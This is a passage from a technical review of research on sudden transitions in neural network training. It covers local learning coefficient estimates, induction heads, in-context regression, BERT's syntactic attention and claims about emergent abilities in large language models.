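The fall in LM3 is harder to link to the induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer, which can't form an induction circuit. Its estimated LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, and a bump in the loss followed, as in the two-layer network. They didn't investigate the cause. So this pattern isn't specific to induction heads, and the timing in the two-layer network could be a coincidence.

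These measurements also don't show that complexity causes anything. Hoogland and colleagues say so and leave the search for a causal connection to future work. Agreement between seeds isn't evidence of causation, because a by-product of learning would also appear in every run.

### Complexity head by head

A single LLC for the whole network can't show which part has changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore adapt the LLC to measure individual attention heads in the same kind of two-layer transformer. They hold all the other weights fixed and let the sampler vary only the weights in one head. They can also replace the training text with another kind, such as computer code, to measure how much a head matters for that kind of text.

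The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape alone, the groups matched the heads' functions at the end of training. In the second layer, the heads that had memorised the most multigrams (common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps) had the highest estimates, and induction heads had lower ones. This supports the idea that a rule needs less information than a table. The falling loss can't explain the difference, because the heads were compared within one checkpoint.

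The measure gave nearly the same estimates for the network's two induction heads on ordinary text at the end of training, but a much higher estimate for one of them on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they removed it, the network's predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and other structural patterns.

They also found a possible explanation for the fall in LM3. They generated text with a one-layer transformer, which can produce only the simpler multigrams, and measured the heads' LLC on this text. These estimates were close to the ordinary ones early in training and began to diverge around LM3, with a relative decrease in every head. Wang and colleagues conclude that some first-layer heads began to lose their simple multigrams and to support second-layer heads instead. Together, the heads could handle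 more complex patterns such as nested brackets. The fall in the whole network's LLC may therefore have more to do with this reorganisation than with the previous-token heads that form during the same stage, but nobody has separated the two effects.

The heads' refined LLCs don't add up to the LLC of the network, because they miss any freedom that requires two heads to change together. Suppose one head contains a weight a, another a weight b, and the loss is (ab − 1)². With the other weight fixed, each head has λ = 1/2. But λ is also 1/2 for both weights together, because you can double one and halve the other without changing the loss. An induction circuit has the same kind of freedom, since a first-layer head can write its record in a different form if the second-layer head changes to read that form.

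Measurements on a new kind of text, such as code, have a further problem because a network trained on mixed text will rarely be at a minimum of the loss for the new text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are probably not minima even for ordinary text, and they trust the order of the estimates more than the values.

Later work on this network uses susceptibilities, which measure how each head responds to small changes in the data. In four independently trained networks, *Structural Inference* (2025) found that the second-largest pattern of variation in these responses separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows the responses through training and again places the formation of the circuit in LM3 and LM4, though it puts the end of LM3 at step 9,000 instead of 8,500, a difference of a quarter of that stage's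 length. Both studies show how the structure develops in more detail than a single LLC curve can, but they start from stages or heads that earlier work had identified, so they can't show that complexity controls the timing.

### Three parts that need one another

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) argues that the jump occurs because the circuit has several parts, each of which learns smoothly but is useless until the others work. This explanation does not refer to complexity.

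Researchers trained small two-layer transformers on sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The network had to give the repeated character's label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising them. It soon learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50 per cent accuracy, and then stopped improving for a long time. When induction heads formed, its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent.

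To find the parts, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They forced some of the network's internal activity to be correct from the first step of training and let it learn the rest.

| What they supplied from the start | How the network learned the rest |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
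| The whole first-layer step | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and copying | Nearly smooth |
| Finding the right label to copy | Smooth, with no plateau |

They concluded that three parts interact. In the Dr Okafor example, the first part records at "Okafor" that the previous token was "Dr", the second matches the new "Dr" to that record, and the third turns the matched token into a prediction. Earlier researchers had mostly overlooked the third part because they assumed copying was easy to learn.

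If the strength of the circuit is the product of the strengths of its parts, gradual growth in each part produces a much steeper rise in the whole:

| Strength of each part | Strength of the circuit |
| --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 73 per cent |

Between the last two rows, each part becomes 1.8 times as strong, while the circuit becomes nearly six times as strong. Training increases this contrast further because each part learns slowly while the other two are weak, as in a deep linear network.

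Singh and colleagues show this in a toy model with three vectors whose product has to match a target. They prove that the toy model's plateau comes from a saddle point. The mathematics is the same as for one mode of a three-layer linear network. For the transformer, they say only that the plateau may indicate a saddle point.

Clamping also helped explain the timing. Adding more kinds of character or more labels delayed the jump. When Singh and colleagues isolated the parts, they found that more kinds of character slowed only the matching and more labels slowed only the copying. This is better evidence than a curve that happens to change at the right time, because they changed one thing and could identify which part caused the delay.

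Their experiments also show a weakness of progress measures, which Reddy (2023) had used to study how induction heads form. The toy model learns one vector smoothly if the other two are correct from the start. In ordinary training, however, a measure of that vector jumps, because the vector's gradient depends on the other two. A sudden change in a measure of one part therefore doesn't show that the part is hard to learn or that it causes the jump.

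The clamped networks don't exactly match parts of the original network. Supplying the first-layer step also separates two kinds of information that the network would normally have to untangle, which makes the remaining task easier. The evidence for smoothness comes from the shape of the loss curves, and the networks were tiny. Language models might have more than three interacting parts, and they would be learning simpler skills, such as n-grams, at the same time.

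### Could complexity still explain the jump?

Clamping favours the account with interacting parts, but it doesn't rule out a role for complexity, because supplying a part also changes λ. This is easy to see in the toy model. Let each vector contain ten numbers and let the three targets have length 1. The vectors start out pointing in the right directions, each with length 0.01. To give λ a meaning at the saddle, we can relabel the data with the model's own outputs, as Furman and Lau do. The table shows how long gradient descent takes to reach half of the target product, in units set by the learning rate, and how λ changes:

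| Vectors still to learn | Time to half strength | λ before | λ after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 99 | 5 | 14 |
| Two | 4.6 | 5 | 9.5 |
| One | 0.7 | 5 | 5 |

Each clamp shortens the plateau and reduces the rise in λ. When only one vector is left to learn, both disappear. A defender of the complexity account could therefore argue that the clamped transformers learned more smoothly because they had less complexity to gain.

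Changing the initial weights distinguishes the two accounts. If all three vectors start at length 0.1 instead of 0.01, the wait falls from 99 to about 9, but λ still rises from 5 to 14. In this model, complexity rises when the product appears but doesn't determine how long that takes. One could run the same test on the transformer and estimate the LLC in clamped runs. If the LLC still rose substantially in a run whose loss fell smoothly, a rise in complexity wouldn't be enough to produce a jump.

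In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on random sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. The best strategy is to count which tokens have followed the current one so far in the sequence. The networks first gave every token the same probability, then used how often each token had appeared, and finally switched quickly to counting pairs. The researchers trace successful learning to an interaction between the layers, and they find evidence that simpler solutions delay the pair-counting one.

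The free energy formula predicts a delay like this even without training dynamics. Suppose a region C, with loss 0.46 and λ = 14, lies between regions A and B from the earlier example. C has the lowest free energy from about 650 samples until about 10,150, when B replaces it. Without C, B would replace A at about 2,325. An intermediate solution therefore delays the move to the best one even for an ideal Bayesian learner.

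The order in which language models acquire bigrams, n-grams and induction is therefore weak evidence for either account. The timing of the jump is stronger evidence, because Singh and colleagues can make it earlier or later by changing a particular part of the problem and can identify which part of the circuit is responsible. Nobody has yet done the equivalent with λ, which would mean changing a network's degeneracy while holding constant everything else that affects its learning speed.

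## In-context linear regression: complexity falls while the loss hardly moves

The language model's estimated LLC fell during only one stage, and only slightly. In a second transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained, the estimate fell much further, over more than half of the run, while the loss barely changed.

This network is trained to do linear regression. Each sequence has a hidden rule, a list t of four random numbers. The network sees examples, each with an input x (also four numbers) and an output y, which is the dot product t·x plus a little noise. It has to predict y for each new x. Because the rule changes with every sequence, the network can't store it in its weights and has to infer it from the examples, which makes this a test of in-context learning.

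### Five stages, two of them falling

The network had 51,717 parameters and trained for 500,000 steps, each on 256 new sequences of eight examples. Hoogland and colleagues divided the run at plateaus in the LLC curve, as they had for the language model. The last column is calculated from their figures in the same way as for the language model, with a multiplier of 66.7.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Change in altered copies' loss |
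| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | +0.02 |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | −0.25 |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | −0.71 |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | +0.02 |

In LR1, the network learned to answer roughly zero every time, which is the best guess without using the examples because t·x is as likely to be negative as positive. In LR2, it learned to use the examples, first getting better at early predictions and temporarily worse at later ones. By about step 23,000, it had stopped gaining more from the later examples, but it kept improving with the first few.

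In LR3 and LR4, the network improved slightly on typical sequences and got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its normalisation layers also shrank to zero. These layers rescale the network's internal activity to a standard size and then multiply each component by a learned weight. As the weights in the last of these layers shrank, the output came to depend on only a few of the 64 components. Training included no weight decay, so no explicit penalty pushed these weights down.

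Over these two stages, the estimated LLC fell by 56, a third of its earlier gain, while the loss fell by only 0.12, less than 5 per cent of its total fall. The change took 280,000 steps, so complexity can change a lot without changing suddenly and while the loss hardly changes. Of the four stage boundaries, only those at the ends of LR1 and LR2 are easy to see in the loss curve.

As with LM3, Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories don't account for these falls, since complexity rises both in deep linear networks and in the usual Bayesian transition. A region with equal loss and lower λ has lower free energy, but they point out that an ideal Bayesian learner wouldn't have been in the more complex region in the first place.

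The regression network might be moving along a valley floor in the loss landscape, as a network with the loss w₁²·w₂⁴ could. If so, the fall in complexity doesn't need a trigger.

### Is the fall really a fall in λ?

The last column of the table shows how much the estimate adds to the loss curve. In LR1 and LR2, the altered copies that the sampler visited didn't improve. After 40,000 steps, the sampler's noise still wiped out practically everything the network had learned. The whole rise of 170 is therefore the fall in loss expressed in other units. But in LR3 and LR4, the copies improved several times as much as the network itself, so its solution became more robust to noise in the weights.

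The shrinking weights may explain the fall in λ, but the argument has a gap. As in the deep linear networks, a weight at zero doesn't lower λ by itself. The reduction would have to come from earlier weights, which can vary freely once no later layer uses their output. For example, Hoogland and colleagues calculate that if one linear map loses a rank and the next has 64 outputs, λ falls by 32. This holds only if the lost component is exactly zero. In the network's embedding, which turns the inputs into internal activity, the weakest component still explained 2.9 per cent of the variance, against about 24 per cent for each of the others. Hoogland and colleagues say they don't know how small a component has to be before it counts as gone, or whether these collapses explain the whole fall.

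The learning rate may also explain the fall in estimated complexity. It rose steadily until step 250,000, in the middle of LR4, and then fell. A higher learning rate may push a network towards regions where noise raises the loss less, and the estimate stopped falling soon after the learning rate peaked. Runs with five random seeds all went through the same stages, but they also all used this schedule. A run with a constant learning rate would help to separate the two explanations.

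### Comparison with the Hessian

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian and its largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. Early in LR2, both measures rose with the LLC. From about step 20,000, they fell while the LLC kept rising. All three fell early in LR3, but from about step 120,000 the curvature rose again while the LLC kept falling. The Hessian measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries.

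This is evidence that the estimate and the trace measure different things, which was seriously in doubt in the grokking experiments. It also counts against the simplest version of the learning-rate explanation, because the curvature was rising while the steps were still getting larger.

It doesn't show that the estimate detects degeneracy beyond curvature, however, because the estimate depends on curvature here too. With these settings, a direction of curvature h contributes about

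h / (2(h + 0.2))

to the estimate. Suppose one direction steepens from h = 10 to 100 while a hundred others flatten from 0.2 to 0.02. The trace rises by 72, but the estimate falls by about 20, although λ hasn't changed. A fairer comparison would put all the Hessian's eigenvalues into this formula and check whether the result follows the LLC curve.

### A general solution that doesn't last

In-context learning can also disappear with more training, as *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports for a classification task. The networks first took labels from the examples in their input, then slowly shifted to labels stored in their weights, even when the examples were enough to solve the task. The training loss kept falling throughout.

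Carroll and colleagues studied the same kind of change in linear regression, using a task that Raventós and colleagues introduced in 2023. The rules now have eight numbers, and training sequences use a fixed list of M rules instead of a new one each time. There are two natural ways to predict y:

- The general solution, ridge regression, treats the rule as unknown and fits one to the examples. It works equally well for rules outside the list.
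- The specialised solution, called dMMSE, compares the examples with each rule on the list and averages the rules, giving most weight to those that fit best. It has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but does worse on new rules.

They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps at values of M from 1 to 32,768, and tested them on new rules throughout training. With few rules, the networks learned the specialised solution directly. With 16 to 128 rules, their loss on new rules fell towards that of the general solution and then rose again.

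| Rules in the list, M | Step with lowest loss on new rules | Solution at the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2,570 | specialised |
| 32 | 3,180 | specialised |
| 64 | 9,200 | specialised |
| 128 | 14,700 | specialised |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | general |

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the loss and complexity terms of the free energy formula. For a short list, the specialised solution should be both simpler and more accurate, so training should not pass through the general one. For a list of intermediate length, the specialised solution should be more accurate but more complex, so training should favour the general solution first and switch to the specialised one later. For a very long list, the specialised solution is only slightly more accurate but much more complex, so the switch should come too late to observe.

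They could estimate the LLC for real networks but not for the ideal predictors. As expected, the estimates for specialised networks rose with M and overtook the estimate for the general solution at roughly the list lengths where the detour began. This match is their best evidence, because it concerns which networks take the detour and doesn't require converting training steps into Bayesian samples.

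But above M = 32, the estimates for specialised networks stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may not have fully learned the specialised solution. The estimates also come from the end of training, while a network with 16 rules started to leave the general solution after 2,570 steps. The LLC of all the networks fell later in training, so these estimates may not describe the two solutions at the time the networks moved between them.

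### Predicted and observed switches

Networks begin to leave the general solution at a later step for longer lists, as predicted. Carroll and colleagues don't predict the step itself, and the formula does badly when used to do so. At M = 32, the switch begins after about 3.3 million sequences, so n / log n is about 217,000. A rough calculation puts the ideal gap in loss between the two solutions at 1.5, so the difference in λ would have to be more than 300,000. With the multiplier of 30 used here, the sampler would produce an estimate that large only if its altered copies had an average excess loss above 10,000, but always answering zero gives a loss of only about 8.

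Assuming that some unknown number of training steps counts as one Bayesian sample would correct the absolute times but not their pattern. The switch comes nearly three times later at M = 64 than at M = 32, while the estimated LLC of the specialised solution hardly changes. The ideal gap in loss shrinks by only about a tenth, because doubling the list adds one bit to what the network has to infer from the examples. Neither the LLC nor the loss gap explains the delay, unless the networks' actual solutions differ a good deal from the ideal ones.

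During training, the LLC spiked at about the time the network started to specialise for some of the shorter intermediate lists, as the account predicts, but for longer ones the spike was small or absent. The networks trained on these longer lists specialised at about the time of the general fall in the LLC, which may have hidden a spike. That fall seems to have begun before step 50,000, while the learning rate was still rising, so the learning rate could be involved here too.

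The formula also predicts that the specialised solution always replaces the general one eventually, yet networks with 362 or more rules kept the general one. Carroll and colleagues consider whether the networks were too small, were trained too briefly or had lost the ability to change, but reach no firm conclusion. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity plays some part.

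### Is a slow drift a transition?

Chen and colleagues define a dynamical transition as a move from one critical point to another, and the move doesn't have to be fast. A slow move from the general to the specialised solution could therefore qualify, but somebody would have to show that the network passes close to a critical point when it behaves like ridge regression, not just that its predictions are similar. The case is weaker still for LR3 and LR4 of the earlier run, because nobody has identified two distinct solutions at their start and end.

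Near the critical sample size of a Bayesian transition, the posterior is split between two regions, but each network in it belongs to one or the other. A single trained network can instead make predictions that blend those of both regions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) predicts transformers' outputs very accurately by treating them as such a blend, in proportions that shift gradually during training.

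They write the log-odds of the specialised solution over the general one as

γN^(1−α) · ΔL − C

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the gap in loss, C is a penalty for extra complexity, and α and γ are fitted constants. The switch is halfway when the two terms are equal. Take α = 0.5 as an example. If C = 10, N has to grow about 2.4 times for the specialised solution's share to go from 10 to 90 per cent. If C = 100, N has to grow by only 9 per cent. The blend is smooth in both cases, but it would sharpen as the complexity gap grows, much as a physical transition sharpens with system size. Comparing the width of the switch across many list lengths would be a better test than asking whether one curve looks abrupt.

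### Explanations without the LLC

Wurgaft and colleagues compress the code and data needed to implement each solution and use the size of the smallest file, rather than λ, as the complexity in their formula. A longer list of rules therefore counts as more complex. With three fitted constants, their model reached an average R² of 0.97 on linear regression. It also predicted that the time before specialisation grows faster than linearly with the number of rules. They confirmed this on a simpler task, guessing the contents of an urn, except at the last two points. In that task, even networks with many rules moved slowly towards the specialised solution, so some apparent thresholds may just reflect short training.

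This supports a trade-off between loss and complexity, but not the one in Watanabe's formula. The penalty C doesn't grow with the amount of data, so it acts like the constant that the formula's leading terms leave out. Wurgaft and colleagues describe Carroll and colleagues' analysis as only qualitative. But they fit their own constants to the transformers' outputs, so their model doesn't explain the speed of training. They suggest that a complexity measure tied to the architecture, such as the LLC, could improve the model.

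Other explanations concern how the two abilities compete. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analyse a model with a gate that chooses between stored answers and the examples. As Carroll and colleagues summarise this account, the examples are more useful for rare classes until the network has seen enough of those classes to store accurate answers. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, find that a hybrid of the two abilities eventually replaces in-context learning and shares parts of its circuit. In their set-up, in-context learning can't emerge quickly unless this slower hybrid strategy is developing too. This fits poorly with the idea of two separate regions, because part of the later solution already exists while the earlier one dominates.

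*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) presents the strongest challenge. Turnbull and Simon study kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Kernel regression learns more complicated polynomials as it gets more data. A simple version of the general solution multiplies each example's x by its y, adds the products and combines the sum with the new x, so it is a polynomial of degree three. The specialised solution also contains terms of higher degree. Kernel regression learns the general solution first, then gets worse on new rules as it adds those terms. They tested their theory in experiments with up to 50,000 samples and calculated its predictions for up to a trillion.

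Like the linear regression that groks, kernel regression is linear in its adjustable parameters, so it has no regions with different λ to move between. Transience therefore doesn't require a change in λ, though λ might still change in a transformer.

Turnbull and Simon also tested transformers, keeping the number of rules fixed but removing the higher-order statistics of the list. This made the rules look more like a sample from a bell curve and substantially delayed specialisation. Since the list was the same length, measuring complexity by the number of stored rules does not obviously explain the delay. Estimating the LLC in these networks would show whether λ had changed anyway.

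Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, instead relate memorisation and generalisation to curvature. They use a single-layer transformer with linear attention, whose training they can solve exactly. But such models are a poor test of transience because, as Turnbull and Simon point out, linear attention can't represent the specialised solution.

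## Syntax in BERT, and apparent jumps in larger language models

The transformers in the last two sections were small and built for research. BERT, a larger language model that became widely used, also has a sudden drop in loss. It learns by predicting the 15 per cent of tokens missing from each passage, using the words on both sides.

### Attention to grammar

In a grammatical analysis, nearly every word depends on another. In "The old dog chased cats", "old" depends on "dog" and "cats" depends on "chased". Researchers already knew that some of BERT's attention heads focus on such pairs, with different heads for different relations. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) asked when this specialization appears during training and whether BERT's grammatical ability depends on it.

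They trained a 12-layer BERT on books and Wikipedia from three random starts. To measure the structure, they took the best head for each grammatical relation and counted how often its strongest attention link joined the right pair of words. To measure ability, they used BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", and one unacceptable sentence, such as "These patients do respect himself". The network is right if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

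The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 (roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens). At the start of this drop, the attention score rose sharply and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy then rose abruptly. The researchers call these two moments the structure onset and the capabilities onset, and date each one by the point where its curve accelerates most. Even a smooth curve has such a point, so this method can't establish that there was a jump.

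Other checks make the jumps more convincing. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous scores, such as the amount of attention on the right word, and when the horizontal axis showed how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. The learning rate had stopped rising at step 10,000, well before the drop. Still, the researchers acknowledge that a better architecture or better optimiser settings might make the jumps disappear.

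### Intrinsic dimension and Fisher information

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also tracked complexity, mainly by measuring the intrinsic dimension of the network's internal activity. They did not use the LLC. BERT produces a vector of 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each input, but the vectors for different inputs may lie near a surface on which far fewer numbers are enough to specify a position.

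To estimate the dimension, they compared each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the vectors spread evenly through d dimensions, the second distance is more than x times the first with probability x^(−d). In one dimension, half of the vectors have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, but in ten dimensions only about one in a thousand does.

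The intrinsic dimension fell for most of training, especially steeply just before the structure appeared. It rose from then until the capabilities onset, then fell again. The second measure, the squared length of the loss's gradient, is a stand-in for Fisher information. It also rose sharply between the two onsets, then declined slowly.

The rise in the gradient measure adds little information beyond the loss curve. In plain gradient descent with very small steps, the loss falls at a rate proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so the measure spikes when the loss drops steeply. BERT's optimiser rescales the steps, which weakens this link but doesn't remove it. The measure can also differ greatly from the Fisher information. For example, at a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero but the Fisher information usually isn't.

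Intrinsic dimension doesn't have this problem, but it describes the network's activity, whereas the LLC describes its parameters. A network with one adjustable weight, which multiplies a fixed hundred-dimensional description of each input, can have an intrinsic dimension of 100 while λ is only 1/2. If a network instead stores an arbitrary number for each of a thousand inputs, with a separate weight for each, λ is 500, but the intrinsic dimension is 1 because the outputs lie on a line.

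The rise in BERT's intrinsic dimension could therefore accompany a rise, a fall or no change in λ. Even the measures in this study did not all move together over the rest of training, since the size of the weights, a third common measure of complexity, rose throughout.

### Suppressing the structure

To test causation, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the network gets some extra training on each task before it is tested.

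| Training | Loss | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 74% |
| Structure encouraged | 2.39 | 0.59 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 75% |

The jump in grammatical ability didn't happen when they suppressed the structure throughout training, and it still followed the structure when they made the structure appear earlier or later. This is much better evidence of cause than the timing in an ordinary run. Comparing finished networks would have missed the connection, because across 25 published BERT networks with different random seeds, the attention score was unrelated to either loss or BLiMP accuracy.

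The results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. The suppressed networks still scored 67 per cent, well above chance, and the researchers accept that such a network eventually develops other ways to represent some grammar. Encouraging the structure didn't improve BLiMP accuracy and made the loss much worse.

The penalty may also remove more than grammar, because grammatically related words are often close together and penalizing attention between them discourages the network from using nearby words in general. The suppressed networks did pay less attention to the nearest words, and they learned to use long stretches of context first. A control run with the same penalty on unrelated words at similar distances would show how much of the damage comes from losing the grammatical links.

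This experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of complexity. The structure might cause grammatical ability directly and raise complexity as a by-product, or it might raise complexity, which then makes the ability possible. In either case, suppressing the structure would remove both the ability and the rise in complexity. The penalty also changes the loss function, so it can move the critical points and change their losses and λ at the same time. A useful first step would be to check whether the estimated LLC still rises in the suppressed runs. The same check would help with Singh and colleagues' clamped transformers.

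The experiments with temporary suppression are hard to explain with a purely Bayesian account. While the penalty was on, the loss had an earlier break at about step 6,000, when the network began to learn its alternative strategy. Removing the penalty well before this break made the structure appear sooner and more strongly than usual. When the penalty was removed long after the break, the usual spike never appeared. Removing it during the break produced the worst networks on every measure. All of these networks finished training with the same loss function on the same kind of data, so a posterior for that loss and data can't explain why they differed. The results depended on the path training took, at least over the first 100,000 steps.

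### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Much of the interest in sudden change concerns far larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. This definition compares separate networks, usually at the end of their training, so it doesn't show whether any one of them changed suddenly. If induction heads form abruptly in every network after about the same number of tokens, there is a jump within each run but none across model sizes. An ability could also grow slowly in every network but become noticeable only in the largest.

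Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps across sizes come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³⁰:

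| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.93 | 2.1 | 11% |
| 0.96 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Accuracy per token rises by the same amount from row to row, but well over half of the gain in the last column comes in the final step. Real tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Multiple-choice scoring can also create a jump, because a model gets no credit until the right option scores higher than all the others. Small tests add to the problem, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

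In four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, accuracy on arithmetic problems with four- or five-digit answers seemed to jump with size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. More test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. But the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so these data can't show how smooth the change is between them.

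Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, though this would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those rules anyway. Their rescoring of Google's LaMDA models is more convincing. The jumps seen under multiple-choice scoring disappeared when they scored the same tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

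Some jumps seem to remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the claimed abilities disappear and lists tasks where it still finds discontinuities, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests intermediate checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve only when the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. This held for accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score.

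This is good evidence that the flat stretch before the improvement isn't just an effect of scoring by accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the change is sudden, because a continuous score can still be a steep function of something that grows gradually, as in the toy calculation for grokking. A large model's loss can also take many training steps to pass through a narrow range, so a change that looks sharp on a plot against loss may happen slowly over training.

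The evidence for real jumps is better within single training runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts that the choice of metric explains some emergent abilities, but cites sharp changes within single runs in continuous metrics, the loss on individual examples and internal representations. BERT's jumps are of this kind. An estimate of the LLC could help distinguish real jumps from effects of the metric, because it doesn't depend on how researchers score the answers. If exact-match accuracy jumps while the token probabilities and the estimated LLC change steadily, the scoring rule is the most likely cause.

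### Smooth curves made of jumps

A network can change suddenly even when its loss curve is smooth. In the BERT runs with the structure suppressed, the network's use of context improved in abrupt steps, first for long contexts and then for shorter ones, while the overall loss on held-out text declined smoothly.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) develop a theory of how abrupt learning could produce a smooth loss curve. They suppose that a network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most useful. If the share of predictions that need the kth piece is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then after n pieces the loss exceeds its minimum by an amount roughly proportional to n^(−α). This is a smooth power law like those found for large models, even though the network learns each piece all at once.

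They tested the idea on 500 versions of the sparse parity task, with α = 0.4. In each version, the answer depends on a different set of three bits, and part of the input identifies the version. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the total loss fell smoothly. If the number of steps needed to learn a version is inversely proportional to its frequency, as their theory assumes, the figures are:

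| Version | Share of examples | Steps needed, relative to the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 34% | 1 |
| 10th | 1.4% | 25 |
| 100th | 0.05% | 630 |

Learning the hundredth version reduces the loss on that version from its starting value to nearly zero, but it reduces the total loss by only about 0.05% of its original value, which is too small a drop to see.

The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across different sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models. For some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but for most it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens in the second group depend on several quanta. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis compatible with both abrupt and gradual curves, so the curves don't test it. The curves also compare models of different sizes,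 so they don't show when any one model learned something.

If the theory is roughly correct, total loss will reveal the acquisition of only the few most common skills. A whole-model LLC could in principle reveal many more. If each skill uses its own parameters, λ for the whole network is the sum of the skills' values. A rare skill counts as much as a common one in this sum, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change how fast the near-optimal volume shrinks.

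The estimator loses this advantage because it undercounts directions in which the loss curves gently, and a rare skill adds little curvature to the average loss. A direction with a curvature of 10 on the examples that need the skill should add 1/2 to λ. With the settings that Hoogland and colleagues used for their small language model, it adds 0.34 to the estimate if every example needs the skill, 0.09 if one in ten does, and 0.0005 if one in 2,000 does. If a skill needed by one in 2,000 examples fixed the values of a thousand parameters, it would raise the estimate by about 0.5, which is less than the smallest change across the five stages they found in that model's training.

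It would help to measure the LLC on text that requires the skill, or in individual attention heads as Wang and colleagues did, but researchers would have to know in advance which skill to look for.

### Degeneracy in models with billions of parameters

The largest language models found with LLC estimates at successive points in training are Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) made these estimates to test whether the LLC predicts how far a network can be compressed, not to look for transitions. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats. Both this number and the estimated LLC rose during training, and the relationship between them was close to linear over a large range of checkpoints (R² = 0.98).

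The estimator therefore tracks something real in large models, but it is less clear that it tracks λ. The paper's theory predicts that λ is proportional to the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values each weight can take, but the paper's straight line is for the number of values itself. Both relationships could look straight over a narrow range. Rounding and sampling both disturb the weights, so anything that makes the loss more sensitive to disturbance could raise both measures. The fit also leaves out some checkpoints.

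The checkpoints are too sparse to test for sudden changes, and they start too late to capture at least one such change. They run from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of about 143,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens, so the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would fall between about steps 1,200 and 2,400, mostly before the first checkpoint.

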